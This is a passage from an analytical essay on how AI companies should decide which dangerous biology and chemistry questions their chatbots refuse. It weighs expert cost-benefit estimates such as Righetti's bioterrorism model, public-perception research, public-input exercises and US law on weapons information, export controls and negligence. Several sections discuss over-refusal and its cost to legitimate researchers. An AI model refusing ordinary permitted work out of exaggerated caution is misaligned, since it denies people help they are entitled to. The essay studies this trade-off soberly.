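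But following experts would not always mean refusing less. People tend to treat very small risks as zero, and Sunstein warns that regulators cannot do so, because a risk of 1 in 500,000 deserves attention when 200 million people face it. Popular chatbots have audiences of that size, and a risk at that rate would harm 400 people. Experts might also want to refuse a laboratory question that looks innocuous to everyone else, if answering it would remove a serious obstacle for a trained attacker.

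The ranking is useful only if the classifier can tell the categories apart, and in June 2026 Anthropic's classifier could not do so reliably enough. The company's August revision reduced refusals in the top row of the table and kept most of those in the middle row. A technocrat would have advised roughly the same if the specialist questions carry as much uplift as the company fears.

### From a capability test to a death toll

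For real categories, the hardest column to fill in is the number of deaths prevented, because companies test what a model can do, not how many deaths would result. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, tried to supply the steps between test scores and deaths for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus.

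His model has six inputs: the number of people in a group, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. He applied the model to about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. He assumed that 20% of the first group, 1% of the second and 0.1% of the third could make a virus at present. He put the chance that an attack would start an epidemic at about one in five, and the deaths from an epidemic at about 2.5 million.

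He then supposed that, in a controlled trial, a future AI system raised the share of science graduates who could complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and that judges from the national security community rated attack plans made with its help as satisfactory. The table gives his results before any safeguards, with ranges he considered 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Estimate | Today's baseline | After AI passes both tests |
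|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for the yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median for deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers' figures came from six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per death. On that estimate, safeguards that halved the added risk would be worth about $50 billion a year, enough to justify a great deal of over-refusal.

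The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. A company that treated its test score as a direct measure of danger would miss this. Some of the increase also comes from Righetti's guess that people without doctorates would be twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help, which no capability test could check. Without that guess, his rounded inputs give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1%.

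Righetti's death toll is also a poor input to a decision rule because it is a median, and expected harm depends on the average. Multiplying his 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, nearly twice the 2,000 in the table. The 2,000 is the median of his simulations, and a few very bad outcomes pull the average well above it. If the uncertainty is lognormal, which is common when several uncertain quantities multiply together, his ranges imply an average about four times the median. A company that used 2,000 or 14,000 would therefore set its threshold too leniently even if it accepted all of Righetti's judgments.

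The reviewers also disagreed more than their similar medians suggest. Their answers split into two opposing groups on whether an attacker could find a suitable virus at all. Righetti gave that part of the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts, which outsiders cannot examine. The model does not divide the added risk among individual requests, so a company would still have to judge how much of that risk comes from any one kind of answer.

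### Numerical limits on risk

Regulators in other industries compare estimates of this kind with fixed limits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

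Koessler and colleagues propose similar limits for the most capable AI systems. A limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. A company that commits to a number in advance cannot decide after seeing its test results that the risk was acceptable all along. It can also hold biology and hacking to the same standard, which would avoid the kind of spread that Tengs and colleagues found.

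But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates instead, and estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates indirectly. A company would choose its risk limit, model how harm could occur, and work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It would then base most decisions on tests for that capability. Righetti's calculation could serve as the middle step.

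Companies have mostly adopted the capability tests without the numbers behind them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as the usual proxy for likelihood and severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework at 10% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, does not include a probability.

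### How much risk is acceptable

The main objection to the technocratic view is that an estimate measures how large a risk is, not how much of it people should accept. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year, spread over about eight billion people, is a risk of about 1.75 in a million per person. By the British nuclear standard, that is just above "broadly acceptable", and the baseline of 2,000 deaths is comfortably below it. Yet Righetti concludes that the same scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm and would probably require targeted safeguards. Because the nuclear limit applies to individual risk, it also treats 14,000 separate deaths every year the same as a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 1.4 million. Many people would consider the epidemic much worse, and no measurement can show that they are wrong.

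Technocrats can reply that cost-benefit analysis can include such preferences. If people would give up more to avoid an epidemic than to avoid the same number of scattered deaths, the analyst can raise H, the size of the harm in the decision rule. Regulators already use workers' choices about risky jobs to estimate the value of preventing a death, and they can use surveys for dangers that nobody is paid to face.

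This reply works only in part, because the answer depends on where the analyst looks for the public's values. Sunstein's students offered about $104 to remove a risk of 1 in a million, which implies $104 million per death prevented, and $221 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies $22 million. The wage studies give $6.1 million. An analyst who dismisses the survey figures as probability neglect has decided which public preferences count, and the data alone can't justify that decision. The wage figure is also weak because it comes from risks that people take for pay. Starr's central claim was that people demand far more safety when someone else imposes the risk. Otway and Cohen rejected his ratio of 1,000 but agreed that control over a risk and the chance to avoid it probably affect whether people accept it, and people who die in an epidemic had neither.

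Sunstein also concedes that when nobody can assign probabilities, people might do well to focus on the worst case. The upper end of Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is more than 80 times the lower end, and it's debatable whether a range that wide counts as a known probability. Kahan and Slovic argue in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that cultural values shape experts' risk assessments too.

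Experts have a stronger claim to decide which requests a company should refuse first than to decide where it should stop refusing. Doubling the value of every death prevented leaves the ranking in the invented table unchanged, so people who disagree about that value can still agree to refuse sustained help with a weapon before elementary questions. They may disagree about the specialist problems, which are worth refusing at $6.1 million per death prevented but not at $3 million. But the order can also change if people dread some kinds of death more than others, for example if they give an epidemic more weight than a chemical attack with the same expected toll.

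## The case for giving public judgment authority

Starr had used accident records to infer which risks people accept. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, a group of psychologists in Oregon, asked people directly. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to bicycles. This approach, known as the psychometric paradigm, produced the main evidence for the democratic view that the people exposed to a hazard should help decide how much of it is acceptable, even when they disagree with experts.

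### What people rate when they rate risk

Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 20 meant twice the risk. They then said how much safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. If Starr was right that societies reach an acceptable balance by trial and error, most items should have needed little adjustment. But participants generally considered current risks too high, and their ratings of current risk had little systematic relationship to their ratings of benefit. They did accept higher risks for greater benefits, as a technocrat would want, but they did not think society had struck the right balance.

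Participants also rated each item on nine scales: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how much the people exposed can control it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

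The researchers averaged the ratings for each hazard and found that many of the scales rose and fell together. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that can reproduce most of a larger set of ratings. With two factors, the average rating of hazard h on scale k is approximately

x(h,k) ≈ a(k)·D(h) + b(k)·U(h)

where D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a(k) and b(k) measure how strongly each scale goes with each factor. The method produces only numbers. Researchers name the factors by looking at which scales go with them most strongly.

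Paul Slovic, one of Fischhoff's co-authors, gave the best-known version in *Perception of Risk* (1987), which covered 81 hazards and 18 scales. One factor, which he called "dread risk", combined lack of control, dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other, "unknown risk", combined being unobservable, new, poorly understood by science, and slow to cause harm. The higher a hazard scored for dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. The factors depend partly on which hazards and scales the researchers include. In the 1978 data, for example, lack of control was associated mostly with being new and poorly understood, while in Slovic's larger set it was associated with dread.

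Lay and expert rankings were especially far apart on nuclear power. Slovic compared how four groups ranked 30 hazards by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, members of a business and service club put it eighth, and 15 professional risk assessors put it twentieth. X-rays also involve radiation, but the experts ranked them seventh and the League members ranked them twenty-second.

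League members and students ranked nuclear power first for risk, even though their estimate of its deaths in an average year was the lowest of all 30 hazards. They did expect an enormous toll in a disastrous year. The experts' risk rankings closely followed annual deaths. The researchers could predict the lay rankings almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and people's own estimates of deaths.

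Slovic concluded that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions". He thought lay people sometimes lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts did, because theirs included the potential for catastrophe, control, fairness and the threat to future generations. He also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power because people took it as a sign that the operators did not understand the technology.

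An epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help would probably score very high on dread. It would be involuntary, hard to control and potentially catastrophic, and most victims would not have benefited from the chatbot. A company that counts only expected deaths leaves all of this out of H, the size of the harm in the decision rule. But the psychometric studies don't show how much to add. A dread rating of six out of seven can't be converted into the number of ordinary deaths that one dreaded death should count as, so the tenfold public weighting used earlier in the invented example could as easily be twofold or a hundredfold.

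The samples were also small and unrepresentative, and the analysis used averages. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, later argued that this made the results look much stronger than they were, and that the usual factors explained only about a fifth of the differences between individuals. The studies are good evidence that people care about more than death counts, but weaker evidence that "the public" has a single view a company could adopt.

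### Consent

A doctor may not enrol a patient in a dangerous trial without the patient's consent, even if the expected benefit to other people is larger than the risk to the patient. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that similar standards should apply to technological hazards, and that people who impose a risk owe those exposed to it information and a chance to refuse. On this view, a company may not expose people to a hazard just because it has estimated the hazard accurately.

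A strict requirement of consent would stop almost everything. Every driver puts strangers at risk, and no driver could get consent from all of them. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he recognised that requiring individual consent would give each person a veto. In 2003 he proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but most people gain from being able to travel.

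Hansson's test is harder for a chatbot to pass. An epidemic could reach people who have never used one, and whether the arrangement benefits them depends mostly on whether they gain from the research the chatbot speeds up. While Anthropic's verification programme for biomedical researchers was open only to American organisations, virologists elsewhere and their fellow citizens bore the risk of misuse without getting the same help. A vote by Americans would not solve this, because they would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone else.

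Refusals can also harm people who never agreed to them. If a refusal delays a treatment, some patients may die who would otherwise have lived. A consent-based defence of strict thresholds must therefore assume that helping an attacker is worse than failing to help a researcher. Many people believe that imposing a danger is worse than withholding a benefit, but a cost-benefit analyst would reject that moral premise. Without it, the consent argument supports giving a say both to people endangered by answers and to people harmed by refusals, and does not favour a stricter threshold.

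### How much evidence is enough

According to the argument from inductive risk (the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis), facts and values are hard to separate, so it is hard to leave the facts to experts and the values to the public. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal contaminant than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

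The same reasoning applies when a company decides whether a new model is below a dangerous capability level. Let q be the probability, given the test results, that the model is above the level. Let M be the cost of wrongly treating it as safe, and S the cost of imposing safeguards it did not need. Treating the model as safe has the lower expected cost when

q·M < (1−q)·S, or q < S / (S + M)

If M is 19 times S, the company should treat the model as safe only when q is below 5%. If M is 99 times S, the limit is 1%. Two people who agree that q is 3% but use these different ratios would disagree about whether to treat the model as safe, and neither would have made a scientific mistake. Anthropic's judgment that Fable 5 was below CB-2 must have depended on some view of how much certainty was enough.

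Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can avoid the problem by reporting q and letting others act on it. Rudner had already objected that settling on a value of q means accepting a hypothesis about the evidence. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, added that scientists make such choices long before they report a result. In one of her examples, pathologists who later looked at the same liver slides from a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancerous raises more false alarms but misses fewer real dangers.

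AI evaluations involve similar choices. When Anthropic's chemists disagreed about how much Fable 5.1 had helped them, someone had to decide how much weight to give the lowest rating. Righetti had to make the same kind of decision when his reviewers were divided. The final number doesn't show these decisions, and a member of the public who supplies only the value of H at the end is too late to influence them.

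Still, the argument shows only that someone's values affect the estimate, and they could be those of the experts, the company or a legislature. It also does not require the public to read test results. Citizens could say how many unnecessary restrictions they would tolerate to avoid one serious mistake, and experts could apply that ratio to borderline evidence throughout their work.

### A private company and a public risk

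Legitimacy is the reason to prefer the public's values to the company's. Breyer and Sunstein wanted experts to have more power over risk, but they meant government officials. A legislature gives such officials their powers and can take them away, and courts can review their decisions. An AI company's safety staff answer instead to executives who sell the model. Someone could accept everything Sunstein says about public error and still object to a company setting the threshold.

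The company also has a financial reason to tolerate more risk than the public would. It bears most of S, because unnecessary refusals annoy customers and cost it sales, but victims elsewhere bear most of M. Suppose that M is 99 times S but the company would suffer only a tenth of M, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Its own interests would then favour treating the model as safe until q reached about 9%, instead of 1%. This can happen without bad faith, because people who see the problems unnecessary refusals cause every day may come to consider them more important.

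The people most at risk from an epidemic are not necessarily an AI company's customers. This weakens the companies' argument that every manufacturer makes safety decisions without holding a vote and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. OpenAI accepts part of the objection to companies deciding alone. Its *Collective alignment* (2025), on a public-input exercise, says that no single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

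### Values or mistakes

All these arguments assume that public judgment contains something worth following. Sunstein challenged this in his 2001 review of Slovic's work, arguing that people make many mistakes about risk. The psychometric studies do not rule this out. People in these studies rated dreaded hazards as riskier, which could mean either that they especially want to avoid dreaded deaths or that dread makes them overestimate the danger.

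People who ranked nuclear power first gave low estimates of the deaths it was causing, which counts against Sunstein's explanation. But their expectations for a disastrous year could have been badly wrong, and there is independent evidence that feelings distort factual judgments. *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) describes research on the "affect heuristic", the tendency to judge a technology's risks and benefits by a general feeling about it. People who have no opinion of a technology and then hear from researchers that it is very risky tend to conclude that it also has few benefits, even though they have learned nothing about the benefits. A person who reads about chatbots and bioweapons may therefore underestimate how useful the same answers are to vaccine researchers. That would be an error about B, the value of an answer to legitimate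 users, rather than a preference that a company ought to respect.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) explained public fears differently in *Fear of Democracy*, their review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. They argued that people form beliefs about risk that fit their vision of a good society, a process they called cultural cognition. For example, people who value free markets tend to see industry as safe, while people who resent inequality tend to see it as dangerous. This could explain why many disputes divide the public itself. According to survey figures that Christiansen and Hallsson cite, 79% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans in the United States accepted that human activity was warming the planet. If people were just bad at statistics, there would be no obvious reason for their errors to follow party lines.

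Kahan and colleagues concluded that if public fears express values, an agency that dismisses them as irrational keeps the law from reflecting citizens' views of what society should be like. They also argued that experts cannot claim to be neutral, because their disagreements follow cultural lines too. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) accepted that experts may know more about the size of a risk, but said they have "no special competence" to choose which vision of society the law should express.

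Sunstein answered in 2006 that when cultural cognition produces factual beliefs, it is mostly a form of bounded rationality, the limited human ability to process information. People pick up beliefs from others like themselves and let their moral commitments influence how they see the facts. He agreed that it is undemocratic for officials to neglect people's values, but thought it "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

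Kahan and his collaborators spent the next decade testing whether the problem was a failure to think carefully. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan's summary of that work, reports that the people most inclined to reason carefully were the most polarised on subjects such as climate change and gun control. In one experiment, participants used a table of numbers to work out whether a skin cream worked. Fewer than half got it right, and people who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics. Other participants saw a similar table about whether gun control reduced crime. For them, skill with numbers helped a great deal when the right answer suited their politics but very little when it did not.

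These results weaken Sunstein's explanation more than his conclusion. They suggest that better reasoning alone won't lead the public to agree with experts, so they also weaken any claim that people would want expert policy if they thought harder. But a false belief held by a clever person out of group loyalty is still false. A refusal that prevents no harm still leaves a researcher without an answer, however sincere the people who demanded it were.

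Kahan's side conceded a good deal. *Fear of Democracy* suggests that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that cost-benefit analysis keeps cultural conflict out of the law. Kahan added that some public demands for regulation are unjust, because people may want the law to mark others as deviant more than they want to prevent harm. He was unsure whether democratic debate about risk could take account of culture without letting one group impose its values on the rest. Kahan and Slovic later wrote that if they had seemed to say democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief, however wrong, "we overstated our position". Given Sunstein's concession about values, the two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Both think public values should count, but they disagree about whether anyone can reliably separate those values from beliefs about the facts.

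Christiansen and Hallsson propose that policy should follow the preferences people would have if they believed the facts. This is attractive in principle, but nobody can observe those preferences directly. A government that follows people's stated preferences will act on some false beliefs, while one that relies on cost-benefit analysis will miss some of people's values. Christiansen and Hallsson favour structured deliberation, in which citizens hear the evidence and can revise their own views, so an analyst doesn't have to guess what they would want.

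Their approach also gives a rough way to tell whether a demand for refusal deserves weight. Suppose someone accepts that answering questions about the structure of DNA doesn't help an attacker, but still wants chatbots to refuse them. That person must have some other reason, perhaps a dislike of AI, which seems a poor reason to deny a student an answer. Now suppose the question concerns a specialist virology problem, and experts put the added chance of an epidemic somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. A person who accepts that range and still wants a refusal may simply care a great deal about avoiding epidemics. Scientists can rule out estimates outside the range, but they shouldn't be the only ones who decide how cautious to be within it.

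### What companies have asked the public

AI companies have run several exercises in public input, though on much broader questions than refusal thresholds. The best known is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 vote on rules for a chatbot that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About a thousand Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software grouped people who voted alike, so the researchers could look for statements with support across the groups. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the results into a set of principles and trained a model on it. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of such principles, notes that researchers selected, grouped and rewrote the statements by hand, so they had considerable influence over the final wording.

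Huang and colleagues compared the public's model with one trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less social bias. This is decent evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but the public's model was a research model. The clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this work and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

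None of the votes settled which biology questions a model should refuse or how many mistaken refusals would be tolerable, because a rule such as "do no harm" could support almost any threshold. *C3AI* also points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards democratic alignment but warns that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. In biology, people who would never ask these questions could outvote the few thousand virologists who need the answers.

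OpenAI's *Collective alignment* exercise asked people to judge specific examples instead of general rules. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* earlier in 2025. For the August exercise, it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two sets of rankings.

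People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but this figure may overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the document, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec's content. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

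OpenAI staff and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. The company adopted some, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check with participants that the proposals matched what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which include its limits on hazardous information. The public could therefore advise on the threshold for dangerous requests, but had the least influence there.

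Participants probably saw few such requests, if any. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the exercise, lists the twelve parts of the Spec that the prompts covered, including fairness, empathy, uncertainty, political manipulation, and how to word a refusal. None is specifically about weapons or hazardous information, although one, "Stay in bounds", is broad enough to include them. An average of about 17 people judged each prompt, so percentages for any prompt that did touch on these subjects would have a margin of error of roughly 24 points, even if the sample was random.

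*CoVal* offers a better way of finding out what people value. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own, which left about 15,000 usable criteria across 986 prompts. The researchers tested whether scores based on these criteria could predict people's preferences between new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking of pairs about 75% of the time, so they are a better guide to the average view than to any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the condensed version of the data favours the dominant views among participants.

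For a refusal threshold, the more serious limitation is that participants judged answers in isolation. OpenAI says they did not weigh one principle against another, and that it needs more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. Someone who prefers a cautious answer to a virology question over a detailed one has not said how much delay to vaccine research they would accept in exchange for that caution. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI.

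In one published example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks a model how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Many people would want the model to refuse. On average, participants disagreed that the model should help as long as its advice stayed within the law. They wanted it to warn the manager about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype.

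## The case for following the law

Legislatures routinely make trade-offs like the one between safety and research, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not ask people to make in their public-input exercises. On the legal view, a company should refuse the requests that the law forbids it to answer and answer the rest. If the public wants chatbots to refuse more, it can elect legislators who will pass a stricter law.

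Anyone can read a statute, challenge it in court or campaign to repeal it, whereas a virologist whose question is blocked by a classifier can rarely see its detailed rules or appeal to anyone outside the company. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) give the law's public legitimacy as the main advantage of designing AI systems to follow legal rules. They add that law has fairly robust methods for balancing competing interests and adapting old rules to new conditions. But they describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" that complements other safeguards, so they support refusing requests the law forbids without claiming that AI systems should answer all others.

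The argument for answering every question the law allows is that people should be free to get information. The First Amendment protects free speech in the United States only from the government, so a company may refuse questions that no American legislature could ban people from answering. If a few companies supply most of the answers people rely on, their refusals could restrict scientific discussion more than any law the Constitution allows.

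### What US law forbids

The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. A 1998 law on chemical weapons also covers anyone who knowingly helps another person "in any way" to violate it.

These laws carry out two treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Both treaties define a weapon largely by its purpose. A laboratory may hold a dangerous pathogen to develop a vaccine but not to use in an attack. Both also commit governments to exchanging scientific information for peaceful purposes, and neither lists questions that nobody may answer. The treaties bind states, which must pass their own laws to control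 people and companies.

American select-agent rules list several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold any of them must register with the government, secure their stocks and submit their staff to FBI checks. But the rules control materials, so people can discuss a listed pathogen without registering.

The law that comes closest to covering a chatbot's answers is section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 1999. It covers teaching people to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical weapons, and distributing information on the subject. Either act is a crime if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The law applies to companies as well as individuals, and the maximum prison sentence is 20 years, according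 to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003).

Senator Dianne Feinstein had proposed a broader version in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate approved it repeatedly, but negotiators from the two houses kept removing it. The US Department of Justice (1997) advised Congress that courts could read the proposal to cover almost all publication on the subject, because any publisher can foresee that some unknown reader will misuse the information. The department suggested requiring the publisher to know a particular recipient's intentions, and Congress adopted that change. Supporters of the legal view can cite this as a public decision about over-refusal. Legislators and government lawyers spent four years arguing on the record about the burden on legitimate readers, whereas Anthropic revised its biology classifier in weeks, with advice from experts it did not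 name.

### Why most information stays lawful

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish people for advocating crime only if they aim to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Instructions are different from advocacy, and the Justice Department argued that this test gives little protection to someone who teaches a technique in order to help with a crime. For example, an architecture professor may show students the plans of a bank, but someone who gives the same plans to robbers to help them is an accomplice, even if the plans came from a textbook.

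The law protects general publication much more. The department found that courts had uniformly refused to hold publishers liable just because misuse of their information was foreseeable. It also doubted that the government could restrict one manual while equivalent information remained available elsewhere, because the restriction would achieve so little. People who set refusal thresholds would say that such a manual provides little uplift.

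*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best-known exception. After a murderer used a manual for contract killers, the victims' families sued its publisher. A federal appeals court let the case proceed, but the publisher had conceded, unusually, that it intended to help criminals. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) notes that most courts have refused to find liability on less extreme facts.

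Prosecutors can also use section 842(p) against a speaker who addresses an audience. In 2006 they charged the activist Coronado over a demonstration three years earlier, alleging that he intended it to further arson. A federal court let the charge proceed in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and Coronado later pleaded guilty.

### Intent, knowledge and chatbots

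An AI company that sells a general-purpose chatbot does not intend to help anyone make a weapon, so most cases would depend on what the company knew. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* argues that proving the required state of mind is nearly impossible at the scale of modern systems. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack, although they knew in general that the terrorist group used their services. By the same reasoning, a company probably isn't liable just because it knows that its model sometimes gives dangerous advice. It might be liable if it trained the model to be helpful even to people who asked for help with crimes.

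The Justice Department thought a person would "know" that a recipient planned a crime if they were aware of a high probability of it, typically because the recipient had made this clear. A chatbot should therefore refuse a user who announces a plan to poison people and asks how to do it. But careful attackers don't reveal their plans, and even if a user announces one, no employee may read the message. It is unsettled whether information that only the model has processed counts as the company's knowledge.

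If an employee reads a flagged conversation and the model goes on helping, it is easier to prove that the company knew. This could tempt companies to monitor their users less closely, although *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* notes that courts might treat wilful blindness to specific cases as knowledge.

Section 842(p) sets a very high cutoff for the decision rule's p, the chance that the user is malicious. Even if a court took "high probability" to mean anything above one half, the cutoff would be 500 times the 0.1% in the starting example. The cutoff would also stay the same no matter how much the answer helped an attacker or how many people the attack could kill. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask a question is planning an attack, and nothing distinguishes that person's message from the others. A company could answer all hundred without knowing that any particular user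 was dangerous.

### Export controls on answers

Export controls can apply to an answer without proof that the company meant to help an attacker. The Commerce Department controls dual-use technology under the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department controls military technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that the controls cover some unpublished information about producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. Giving such information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Published information and fundamental research are generally exempt.

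Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that these exemptions do not cover every chatbot answer. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that no single source contains, and a reply to one user is not "published" just because anyone may use the chatbot. The company that runs the model is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model.

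The article describes how the Law Reform Institute, a group that works on AI and export law, tested models from four American developers. Every model answered straightforward questions about at least one category of equipment with information that the military rules would probably control. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate, and the tests do not show how often models give such answers in ordinary use. Still, the results suggest that companies may already be answering questions that the law forbids them to answer for some users.

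A company would find it very hard to turn these rules into a refusal threshold. Experts may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, and the result depends on who receives it. An answer that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada may be illegal to give a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about their nationality and location. The company could refuse everything that might be controlled, but the controls cover so much of engineering and other technical fields that the model would lose much of its value.

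Bloomfield and colleagues add that the controls can hinder safety testing. Many biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, and a licence to share test results with them can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. A separate rule forbids Americans from providing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not cover good-faith safety tests, but want the government to confirm it. They also see a benefit in the controls, since a company that fears liability for illegal exports has more reason to test what its model can reveal.

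### Reasonable care

Even if no statute forbids an answer, someone it harms may sue the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Let C be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the resulting loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

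C < P·L

For a chatbot, the precaution could be refusing a request. C is then the benefit that legitimate users lose, and P·L is the expected harm of answering. The test is therefore the same as the decision rule, except that a judge or jury applies it after the harm has happened.

The formula can also show how far to widen a safety margin. Suppose a wider margin would cost legitimate users $3 million a year. If it reduced the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, and the company could reasonably leave it out. If it reduced the chance by 1 in 1,000, it would prevent $10 million, and leaving it out would be negligent.

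Under negligence law, a company could not defend a lenient refusal threshold just by showing that its competitors were equally lenient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. What counts as reasonable can therefore change as soon as better classifiers or new evidence of uplift appear, which gives negligence law an advantage over a fixed list.

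It is less clear whether such a lawsuit would succeed. The constitutional protection for publishers might extend to chatbots. A company might also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, this protection is weaker when a company writes the examples that train its model, because the company then looks more like the author of the answers. Since developers use such examples to teach refusals, safety work could increase a company's legal risk.

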